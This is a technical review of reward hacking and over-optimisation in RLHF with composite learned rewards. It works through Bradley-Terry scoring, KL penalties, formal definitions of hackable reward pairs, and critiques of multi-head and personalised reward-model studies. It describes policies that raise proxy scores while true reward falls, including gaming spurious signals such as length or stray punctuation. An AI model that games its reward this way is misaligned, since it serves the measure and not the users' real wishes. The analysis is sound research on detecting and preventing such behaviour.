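# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when a learned reward mixes several preference directions

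## What is a learned reward, and what does it mean to over-optimise it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. No rule determines whether a reply was helpful, tactful or too long in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. Developers have to build the reward function from human data.

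*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human judgements of its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the reward model. In this last step the language model is called the "policy", a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

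Developers usually want more than one quality in a response, such as helpfulness and brevity. The reward is then a mixture, and someone has to decide how much each part counts.

### From comparisons to a score

The human judgements are mostly comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal response from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such picks into scores. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

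P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1 higher than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. With no gap it is 0.5.

Training uses this formula to infer rewards from the recorded preferences. For each judged pair, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty small. The penalty is 0.31 when r(chosen) is 1 higher than r(rejected), and 1.31 when it is 1 lower.

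The predicted preference between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The basic model also assumes that all annotators share one scale. If half of them prefer short replies and half prefer long ones, the best fit for a short reply paired with a long one is a difference near zero, which matches neither group's preference. This is one reason to use several scores instead of one.

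### A preference as a direction

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer on top. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x,y). The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3, by Liu and colleagues' count. The last layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, which is a dot product:

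r(x,y) = w · φ(x,y).

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, draw the consequence that a preference is a direction in feature space. Put the score into the Bradley-Terry formula and what remains is w · (φ(x,chosen) − φ(x,rejected)). Each judged pair is thus an arrow from the rejected response to the chosen one, and w fits the pair when the arrow points its way. With the features held fixed, finding w is ordinary logistic regression. (In standard training the features change along with w, but any finished reward model of this kind still has the form above.)

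Preference directions can be combined in a weighted sum. If w1 tracks helpfulness and w2 tracks brevity, then w = k1 w1 + k2 w2 is a vector with the same number of entries, and its score is k1 times the helpfulness score plus k2 times the brevity score. The numbers k1 and k2 are the mixing weights. Combining any number of directions this way gives a single direction, which an optimiser can use like any other reward model.

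Suppose somebody asks the assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the assistant has only three possible replies. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Brevity | Mixture, weights 1 and 1 | Mixture, weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| "Use cold water." | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A long ramble | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

With equal weights, the curt reply scores 1 point higher than the full instructions, so the mixture predicts that people would choose it 73% of the time. Halving the weight on brevity gives the full instructions the higher score.

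A sum of two separately trained reward models can be written in a similar form, but each model has its own features, so their preferences are not two directions in a shared space. One could concatenate the two feature vectors and treat the sum as a direction in the longer space, but the two halves would still come from different networks, which may make different mistakes. Directions over shared features all depend on the same network, so anything it fails to represent is missing from all of them.

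Other components have no learned features. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe training in which a checker verifies that an answer is correct while a second signal scores its length, or in which unit tests check a program while another term rewards speed. A rule that gives a reward of 1 to any response under 200 tokens is a step function, so shortening a response from 400 tokens to 210 doesn't change the reward. Developers combine such signals with weighted sums or constraints, or put them on a common scale first. A result about a composite of learned rewards may not apply to a composite of these signals, or vice versa.

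### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary samples. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses from the new policy π, where π_ref is the starting, or reference, policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

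Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and another network estimates the expected reward at each token. The "advantage" is the actual outcome minus this estimate. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also clips each update. Once a token with a positive advantage is more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was under the policy that generated the batch, for some small ε, making it even more likely does not improve the training objective. Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy.

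Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the additional network. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Under equal weights, the three jumper replies have rewards of 2 for the full instructions, 3 for the curt reply and −2 for the ramble. If these replies form a group, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so their advantages are +0.46, +0.93 and −1.39 respectively. (*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.) Multiplying every reward by ten would leave these advantages unchanged, but changing one mixing weight relative to the other would alter them.

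Left alone, all of these methods pursue the score wherever it leads. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, so that training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ∥ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss. *DeepSeekMath* calls the PPO version the standard approach to mitigating over-optimisation of the reward model. But Lambert notes that much of the recent training on automatically checkable rewards turns the penalty off.

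The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. At β = 1, scoring 1 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Doubling all the mixing weights therefore has the same effect in this objective as halving β. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of the purpose. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little increase in KL.

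### Proxy reward, true reward and hacking

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The true reward is what the people concerned want. Nobody can measure it directly, so experiments need a stand-in, such as human raters, a larger reward model or a test suite.

Return to the jumper, and suppose that its owner only wants the stain out, so that the true reward is the helpfulness score alone: 3, 1 and 0. The assistant starts out giving each reply a third of the time. Applying the exact solution to the equal-weight mixture gives these averages:

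| Penalty β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 2.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 2.71 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.88 | 1.24 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly removes the ramble, which scores lowest on both rewards. Heavier optimisation replaces full instructions with "Use cold water." The proxy reward increases with each row of the table, while the true reward rises at first and then falls below its starting value. This pattern is over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues present as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

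Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy does improve at what the proxy measures, on new prompts as well as old, but the proxy doesn't fully capture the intended goal.

Reward hacking is closely related to over-optimisation, and researchers use the terms loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward over-optimisation among several synonymous or closely related terms. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses both names for the same thing, and includes cases where performance levels off without falling. Distinguishing them is more useful. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but that the true reward does not favour.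 Over-optimisation is a fall in the true reward while the proxy still rises. Reward hacking can happen without over-optimisation. For example, at β = 2 the assistant already gives the curt reply 59% of the time, up from 33%, yet the owner of the jumper is better off on average than before training.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write J(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J*(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

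J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

In other words, the two rewards rank two policies in opposite order. Under equal weights, "always give full instructions" and "always give the curt reply" are such a pair. The definition requires only that an improvement on the proxy could make things worse, even if training would never move from one policy to the other.

This is a very strict standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The jumper example shows why. With the weight on brevity halved, the mixture ranks the three replies correctly, but the gaps between their scores are still wrong, so it can misrank policies that choose at random. It scores always giving the curt reply above tossing a coin between the full instructions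 and the ramble, 2 to 0.75, while the true reward scores the coin toss higher, 1.5 to 1. For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair exists, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The test considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The equal-weight mixture is hackable by this test, since its correlation with the true reward is about 0.6 over the starting replies, and maximising it lowers the true reward from 1.33 to 1. The half-weight mixture is not, because it scores the full instructions highest. This test is closer to what a developer would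 worry about, but it checks only the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before then.

Both components of the jumper reward measured what they were meant to measure, but the weight given to brevity was wrong. Pan and colleagues called this kind of error misweighting in a 2022 classification that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites. Li and colleagues extend the idea of a hackable pair to combined rewards. They define multi-reward hacking as the case where every policy that maximises the combined score does worse on the true reward than some policy with a lower combined score, and they stress that this is a property of the combination, not of any one component.

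A learned direction can also be spurious, meaning that it predicts people's choices in the training data without being what they want. For example, if the more helpful replies in the training comparisons also tended to use bulleted lists, the reward model may give credit for the bullets. A spurious direction can be part of the vector that a developer has labelled "helpfulness", and then no choice of mixing weights will separate it from actual helpfulness.

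## How are preference directions found, and do they reflect what people want?

Mixing weights cannot repair a flawed preference direction, so it matters how the directions are found. Researchers have three main methods. They can train a direction for each quality that annotators have rated, extract directions statistically from ordinary comparisons, or learn a small set of directions together with separate mixing weights for each user. In all three, a direction is usually a "head", the set of last-layer weights that produces one score.

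### Heads trained on ratings

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has five heads, each trained to predict the ratings for one of these attributes rather than choices between responses. The team discarded about half of all annotations to improve agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was then 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, so the heads for those two attributes learned from much noisier ratings than the helpfulness head.

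A developer still has to choose the mixing weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

because these weights best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 judged pairs. But the ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, which leaves the data with little to say about how to divide the weight between them. Suppose one reply has ratings of 4, 2 and 4 on the three attributes, and another has 2, 4 and 4. The published weights score them 6.0 and 6.3. Exchanging the first two weights reverses the scores. Replies like these are rare in the dataset, so either set of weights would fit it about equally well. A policy in training could start producing them often.

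*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model of the same type with more heads. It has 19, fitted to ratings from eight datasets. Humans supplied some of the ratings and GPT-4 supplied others, so ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one for each source. The GPT-4 head tracks what GPT-4 rates as helpful.

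ArmoRM sets its mixing weights separately for each prompt. A small "gating network" takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Training fits this network to pairwise preferences and leaves the heads unchanged. The purpose is to let safety count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for less when it asks for help with mathematics. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, does not summarise ArmoRM's mixture as a single direction because the effective direction changes from prompt to prompt. For any one prompt, however, the direction is fixed because the gate's input doesn't include the response. A policy searching for a high-scoring answer to that prompt is therefore still optimising along a single direction.

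Rating a quality separately does not keep it out of the other heads' scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads correlated strongly with its verbosity head, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues had expected that a model trained to predict verbosity explicitly could distinguish it from quality. This was easier in their own data, where the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset.

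On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while scores on easy chat questions fell slightly. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional data and the comparison includes no version with the same 19 heads and fixed weights.

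### Components extracted from comparisons

Ratings on many attributes are expensive, while plain comparisons are plentiful. Luo and colleagues therefore tried to recover several preference directions from comparisons alone. Their Decomposed Reward Models rely on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. It works as follows:

1. Run about 550,000 judged pairs through an existing model and record the features of every response.
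2. For each pair, subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. Call the result z.
3. Apply PCA to these differences. The first component is the direction along which they vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A model with 2,048 features has 2,048 components.
4. Keep the first 50 components. PCA doesn't determine their sign, so a component could equally well reward a quality or punish it. Include the negative of each one, which makes 100 heads.
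5. For a new user, take a few judged pairs and compute the Bradley-Terry penalty L of each head on them. Give head i the weight e^(−L_i), divided by the sum of these values over all the heads.

The last step is a softmax, which gives every head some weight and more to those that better fit the user's examples. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the heads' outputs.

Luo and colleagues first tested heads one at a time, using features from Gemma-2B, a small reward model. The first component, head_0, was correct on 73.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 73.3% for a single head trained in the normal way on the same comparisons. Other components did far better than the trained head on particular qualities. The best component was correct on 96.4% of pairs that tested humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained head, and on 79.8% of pairs that tested user-friendliness, compared with 50.6%.

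These accuracies are too high because each comes from the best of 100 heads, chosen on the same pairs used to measure accuracy. The subsets for individual qualities contain a little over 80 pairs each. If 100 heads independently ranked 80 pairs at random, the best of them would still be right about 64% of the time. Luck can't explain the humour result, but it could easily explain a 0.2-point advantage on RewardBench. The trained head also did better in some comparisons, including safety, where no Gemma component matched it.

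A component can score highly on humour without being a humour direction. The best component for humour, head_9, also tied for best on user-friendliness. With a larger model, Llama-3-8B, the best humour components were numbers 7 and 37. Luo and colleagues note that they did not examine each component individually, and that some could capture harmful preferences.

The more practical test used a new mixture for each of five qualities (user-friendliness, storytelling, creativity, scientific rigour and humour), and each mixture was fitted to five pairs. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the five qualities.

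| Heads | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, not fitted to the five pairs | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| Random heads, uniform | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random heads, Gaussian | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| PCA components and their negatives | 0.900 | 0.931 |

The PCA mixtures did best, but part of their advantage over the trained head did not come from PCA. On Gemma, mixtures of 100 random directions, fitted the same way, achieved nearly three-quarters of the PCA mixtures' improvement over the trained head. On Llama, they achieved at most a little over a third. Both kinds of mixture had five examples of the quality in question, while the trained head had none.

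The weighting formula helps to explain why even random directions work. The penalties of a head and its negative differ by exactly the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in the user's examples. If that average is 0.5, the head receives e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the weight of its negative. When the gaps are small, each component's net weight is roughly proportional to its average gap. Apart from a rescaling of the features, the weighted sum of the components is then approximately the average of the user's own difference vectors, restricted to the first 50 components. PCA filters this average, but the information about what the user likes comes from the five examples.

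### Variance is not preference

PCA ranks directions by how much the differences between chosen and rejected replies vary along them, not by how well they predict choices. Suppose people always choose the more accurate of two replies, and its accuracy score is always 1 point higher. The chosen reply is 4 points longer in half of the pairs and 4 points shorter in the rest. The length difference then has a variance of 16, and the accuracy difference has a variance of zero. PCA therefore ranks length first and accuracy last, even though accuracy predicts every choice and length predicts only half of them.

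Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the two properties are nevertheless connected, though they call the relationship approximate. They start from the usual objective, the average of log σ(w · z), and subtract a penalty λ‖w‖² to keep w small. At the best w the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw = 0,

where E stands for the average over pairs. For small scores they replace 1 − σ(t) with 1/2 + ct, where c is some constant. They also assume that the differences z have an average of zero, which makes the 1/2 drop out. What remains is

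cΣw = 2λw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Any w that satisfies this is an eigenvector of Σ, and the eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components.

The problem is that the constant c is negative. The slope of 1 − σ(t) at zero is −1/4, so c = −1/4 and the condition becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0, a reward model that gives every response the same score. A better approximation would give the same result, because w = 0 is also the exact optimum of the penalised objective when the differences average to zero. Fixing the length of w at 1, as Luo and colleagues do in an earlier step, does not help either. To the same order of approximation, the best direction is then the one with the least variance, which PCA ranks last.

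Subtracting the average difference is what breaks the argument. That average points from rejected responses towards chosen ones, so it carries much of the information about what people prefer. If it stays in, the approximate solution is

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹m,

where m is the average difference, I is the identity matrix and Σ now stands for the average of zzᵀ without centring. This is the average difference, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. PCA without centring could also find something close to m, provided that m is large compared with the other variation, and its first component would then predict choices well.

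The average difference predicts choices well in practice. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) computed it on the features of Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used two collections of judgements that record who made each one, PRISM (1,500 participants from 75 countries) and Community Alignment (15,000 from five). With no further training, the average difference predicted 59.1% of held-out choices on PRISM and 63.8% on Community Alignment, compared with 59.0% and 63.6% for Skywork's own trained head.

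This probably isn't why head_0 did well, though, because Luo and colleagues report in their appendix that they used the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library whose PCA subtracts the mean. A more likely reason is that the features came from models already trained as reward models. Such training spreads responses out along the direction that the model uses to score them. Some chosen responses are far better than their rivals and others only slightly better, so this direction could have both a large variance and a mean well above zero. PCA would then be recovering a preference that the model had already learned from supervised training.

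Luo and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model that had not been trained as a reward model. The fitted PCA mixtures scored 0.796 on the five qualities, compared with 0.746 for a trained head and 0.630 for random heads. PCA components are therefore useful even when the features don't come from a reward model. But these mixtures were again fitted using examples of each quality, so their success doesn't show that variance alone is enough to find what people want.

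### Separate weights for each person

Luo and colleagues' "users" were qualities such as humour, each with a clear and consistent preference. Real people are harder to model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows an approach from recommender systems, which predict a person's taste in films partly from other people's ratings. It learns a small number B of shared heads and gives each user B non-negative mixing weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the heads and everyone's weights together to predict the recorded choices. For a new user, LoRe keeps the heads fixed and fits only the B weights.

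LoRe reports 71.0% accuracy in predicting choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley-Terry model, with fewer than four examples per user on average. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by 40 annotators, the best figures were 66.5% and 63.7%.

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to find out how much of such a gain really comes from personalisation. It splits a user's weights into two parts:

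user's weights = population weights + personal deviation.

Setting every deviation to zero leaves one reward for the whole population, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed. Unlike LoRe, the method allows negative weights, so it can represent people who want opposite things. For example, if the only shared head rewards brevity, a negative weight can represent somebody who likes long answers, which LoRe cannot do.

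Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe and their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to 200 Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. LoRe memorised its training data, with an accuracy of 0.995 on training pairs but 0.61 on new ones, below the unmodified Skywork model's 0.64. Reward Basis Decomposition reached 0.725 on training pairs and 0.67 on new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to regularisation, because their method penalises large weights and they ran LoRe without its optional penalty.

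The whole improvement came from the population direction. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. The result was the same without the penalty on the deviations, and with only the users who had at least 200 comparisons. On PRISM, too, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's, chosen at random.

A null result like this could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on preferences they had created themselves. They invented 60 users with known and often conflicting tastes, and had a language model write the responses. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of choices, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. They also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM features, which half of the users favoured and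 half opposed. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The method finds personal preferences when they are strong and lie along a direction in the features. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that the features encode in some other way. They tested only two datasets and one underlying model. Even among the invented users, the method matched only about half to the correct direction. The choice of features may also matter, because Skywork learned to score responses the same way for everyone, and that training may have discarded distinctions on which people disagree.

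### A perfect predictor that was not a preference

LoRe's earlier figures need rechecking. Eldagla and colleagues ran its public code and found that it stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone, and accuracy on held-out pairs was about 0.98. With the formatting corrected, accuracy was about 0.59, no better than the original reward model's.

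Eldagla and colleagues report that this fault affected the published accuracies, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers. The PRISM figure of 71.0% is therefore in doubt. Eldagla and colleagues do not say how much it would change, or whether the fault also affected the Reddit results.

The bug is an unusually clear case of a spurious direction. All of LoRe's heads converged on the one direction that encoded the punctuation. Testing on new pairs did not reveal the problem because those pairs had the same fault. A policy trained on that reward would have scored higher for avoiding stray brackets, which no user had asked for.

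Even without a bug, good accuracy does not identify a unique direction. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions' scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, but the directions themselves had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The data determined how to score responses like those in the dataset but left much of the direction undetermined. A policy that moves away from such responses could reach ones that the two directions score differently.

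A preference direction that does well on the dataset it was fitted to can do worse on another. The direction fitted to PRISM beat Skywork's own head on PRISM, by 63.3% to 59.0%, but lost to it on Community Alignment, by 59.8% to 63.6%.

Naming directions is risky for similar reasons. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for writing pairs of texts that differed in one quality, then computed a direction for that quality from each model's texts. The two directions were nearly the same for creativity but partly opposite for repetition, even though both sets of repetition texts looked correct on inspection.

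### Fitting weights to a handful of examples

A new user might supply five comparisons before losing patience, which is too few to rule out chance matches among 50 candidate directions. Suppose none of the 50 is related to the user's taste, so each favours the chosen response in half of all pairs. A given direction or its negative then has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all five choices, so on average about three of the 50 will match by luck. With 15 comparisons, the expected number falls to 0.003.

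The softmax weighting reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a direction that scores well by chance still gets somewhat more weight than the rest, though only somewhat. Luo and colleagues found that results were unstable with three examples, and that using fewer heads could work better in that case.

Eldagla and colleagues tested the same situation with real people. They fitted the shared heads and population weights to 140 users, then learned only a personal deviation for each of 60 others.

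| Examples from the new user | Change in accuracy from adding a personal deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
| 10 | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
| 50 | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

Learning a newcomer's own weights did no better than using the population's weights at any sample size. The losses were small, and the loss at five examples was within the variation across three runs.

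Five examples helped a lot in one study and not at all in the other, most likely because the studies tested different kinds of preference. Five examples from a humour test all point the same way, and the baseline there was a trained head that had learned general preferences. Five choices by one person concern different subjects and may reflect mood, carelessness or a preference that most people share. Eldagla and colleagues' baseline had already learned the shared part. Fitting to a few examples therefore looks promising for a sharply defined taste, such as a request for funnier answers, but much less so for inferring an individual's taste from a few ordinary clicks.

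### From judging pairs to guiding a policy

These accuracies were all measured on pairs of existing responses, but a reward model is used to guide a policy towards new ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether accuracy on existing pairs predicts success at guiding a policy. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. Human raters found both kinds of answer good in general, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave about 4.9 out of 5 to answers that covered the points and about 1.5 to those that avoided them.

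Ma and colleagues then used six general-purpose reward models to guide a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They tried best-of-16 sampling and PPO. A larger language model scored how well the answers covered the user's points. The scores below are averages over three subject areas. Before any optimisation, the small model scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Score after best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
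|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, but the least accurate one came a close second. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Two older benchmarks predicted the results less well, with correlations of 0.14 or lower. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The new benchmark's correlations also depend heavily on the smallest InternLM2 model, and leaving it out would raise them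 to 0.7 and 0.9.

The PPO runs had no KL penalty. In 7 of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, the trained policy scored below the untrained one, whereas best-of-16 improved the score in all 18. Under Skywork 8B, PPO raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 and cut the score on society questions from 0.138 to 0.022. This looks like over-optimisation, but Ma and colleagues do not report whether the proxy reward kept rising, and unstable training could cause similar drops. The judge agreed with humans on 97.5% of the benchmark's own well-written pairs, but this does not guarantee similar agreement on the output of a degraded policy.

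Wang, Dong and colleagues optimised a policy against a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. After PPO, the score on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by GPT-4, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. But the score on TruthfulQA, their measure of correctness, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. When they used the same weighted sum to pick the best and worst of ten responses and trained on those pairs instead of using PPO, the TruthfulQA score did not fall, which suggests that the weights alone don't explain the drop.

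This work contains no comparable evidence for PCA-derived directions or per-user weights. Luo, Bose, Eldagla and their colleagues all evaluate only pairwise accuracy. None optimises a policy against the fitted mixtures, so none measures over-optimisation. Bose and colleagues describe one obstacle to such a test: the people in a stored dataset are not available to judge new responses, and language-model judges tend to favour majority tastes. Simulated users would avoid this problem. Some of Bose and colleagues' test users were artificial, each with a true reward that was a known mixture of ten existing reward models. An experimenter could optimise a policy against LoRe's estimate of that mixture and check the result against the true reward.

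## Why does optimisation exploit a direction that merely correlates with the intended preference?

Optimising against a preference direction changes how often each kind of response appears. A direction that ranked responses well when they were common before optimisation may rank the newly common ones badly. A short calculation shows whether this does damage or only wastes effort.

### When both rewards are linear

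Suppose that the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The proxy reward is w · φ. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of each response by e^(w·φ/β) and rescales. For a normal distribution, this leaves the spread of the features unchanged and moves their mean by

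Σw / β.

The policy therefore moves along Σw rather than w, so a feature with no weight in w still changes if it correlates with one that has weight. The way to increase a rewarded feature with the least KL divergence is to raise the probability of responses that already have it, which also increases the other features those responses tend to have.

The KL divergence of the new policy is wᵀΣw / (2β²). Since wᵀΣw is the variance of the proxy reward over the starting responses, the proxy reward rises by √(2·KL) of its own standard deviations. If the true reward is also linear in the features, then

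rise in true reward = √(2·KL) × ρ × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward.

At a KL divergence of 8 nats, √(2·KL) is 4, so a perfect proxy would raise the true reward by 4 standard deviations. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 would raise it by 2.4, which is 40% less, but more optimisation would still always increase the true reward. With a negative correlation, the true reward would fall from the first step. In this setting, the true reward therefore cannot rise and then fall.

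Gao and colleagues derive a similar result for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. With normal distributions, each extra point of proxy reward is worth, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any proxy gain is real. This is "regressional" Goodhart, one of four types in a classification that Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the simple case above, though, the correction only lowers the predicted gain. It doesn't change which response scores highest.

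Gao and colleagues measured the true reward with a gold reward model and saw it fall, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

### When the true reward bends

The true reward can fall only if it departs from the linear model in some way. In the simplest case, it stops increasing along some feature. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Responses have a quality q and a length s, both measured in standard deviations from the starting average, with a correlation of 0.3. Longer responses tend to be somewhat better. People want quality but dislike extreme lengths, so the true reward is q − 0.1s². The reward model scores q + bs, where b is the undeserved credit that it gives to length. Write t for 1/β, so that a larger t means harder optimisation. The mean of q then rises by (1 + 0.3b)t, the mean of s rises by (0.3 + b)t, and the true reward changes by

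(1 + 0.3b)t − 0.1(0.3 + b)²t².

The gain from quality grows in proportion to t and the penalty for length grows with t², so the gain is larger at first but the penalty eventually overtakes it.

| Credit for length, b | Correlation with true reward at the start | t at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | Gain at 19.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.85 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
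| 0.5 | 0.91 | 8.98 | 62.6 | 5.17 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 55.6 | 1,543 | 27.8 | 5.9 |

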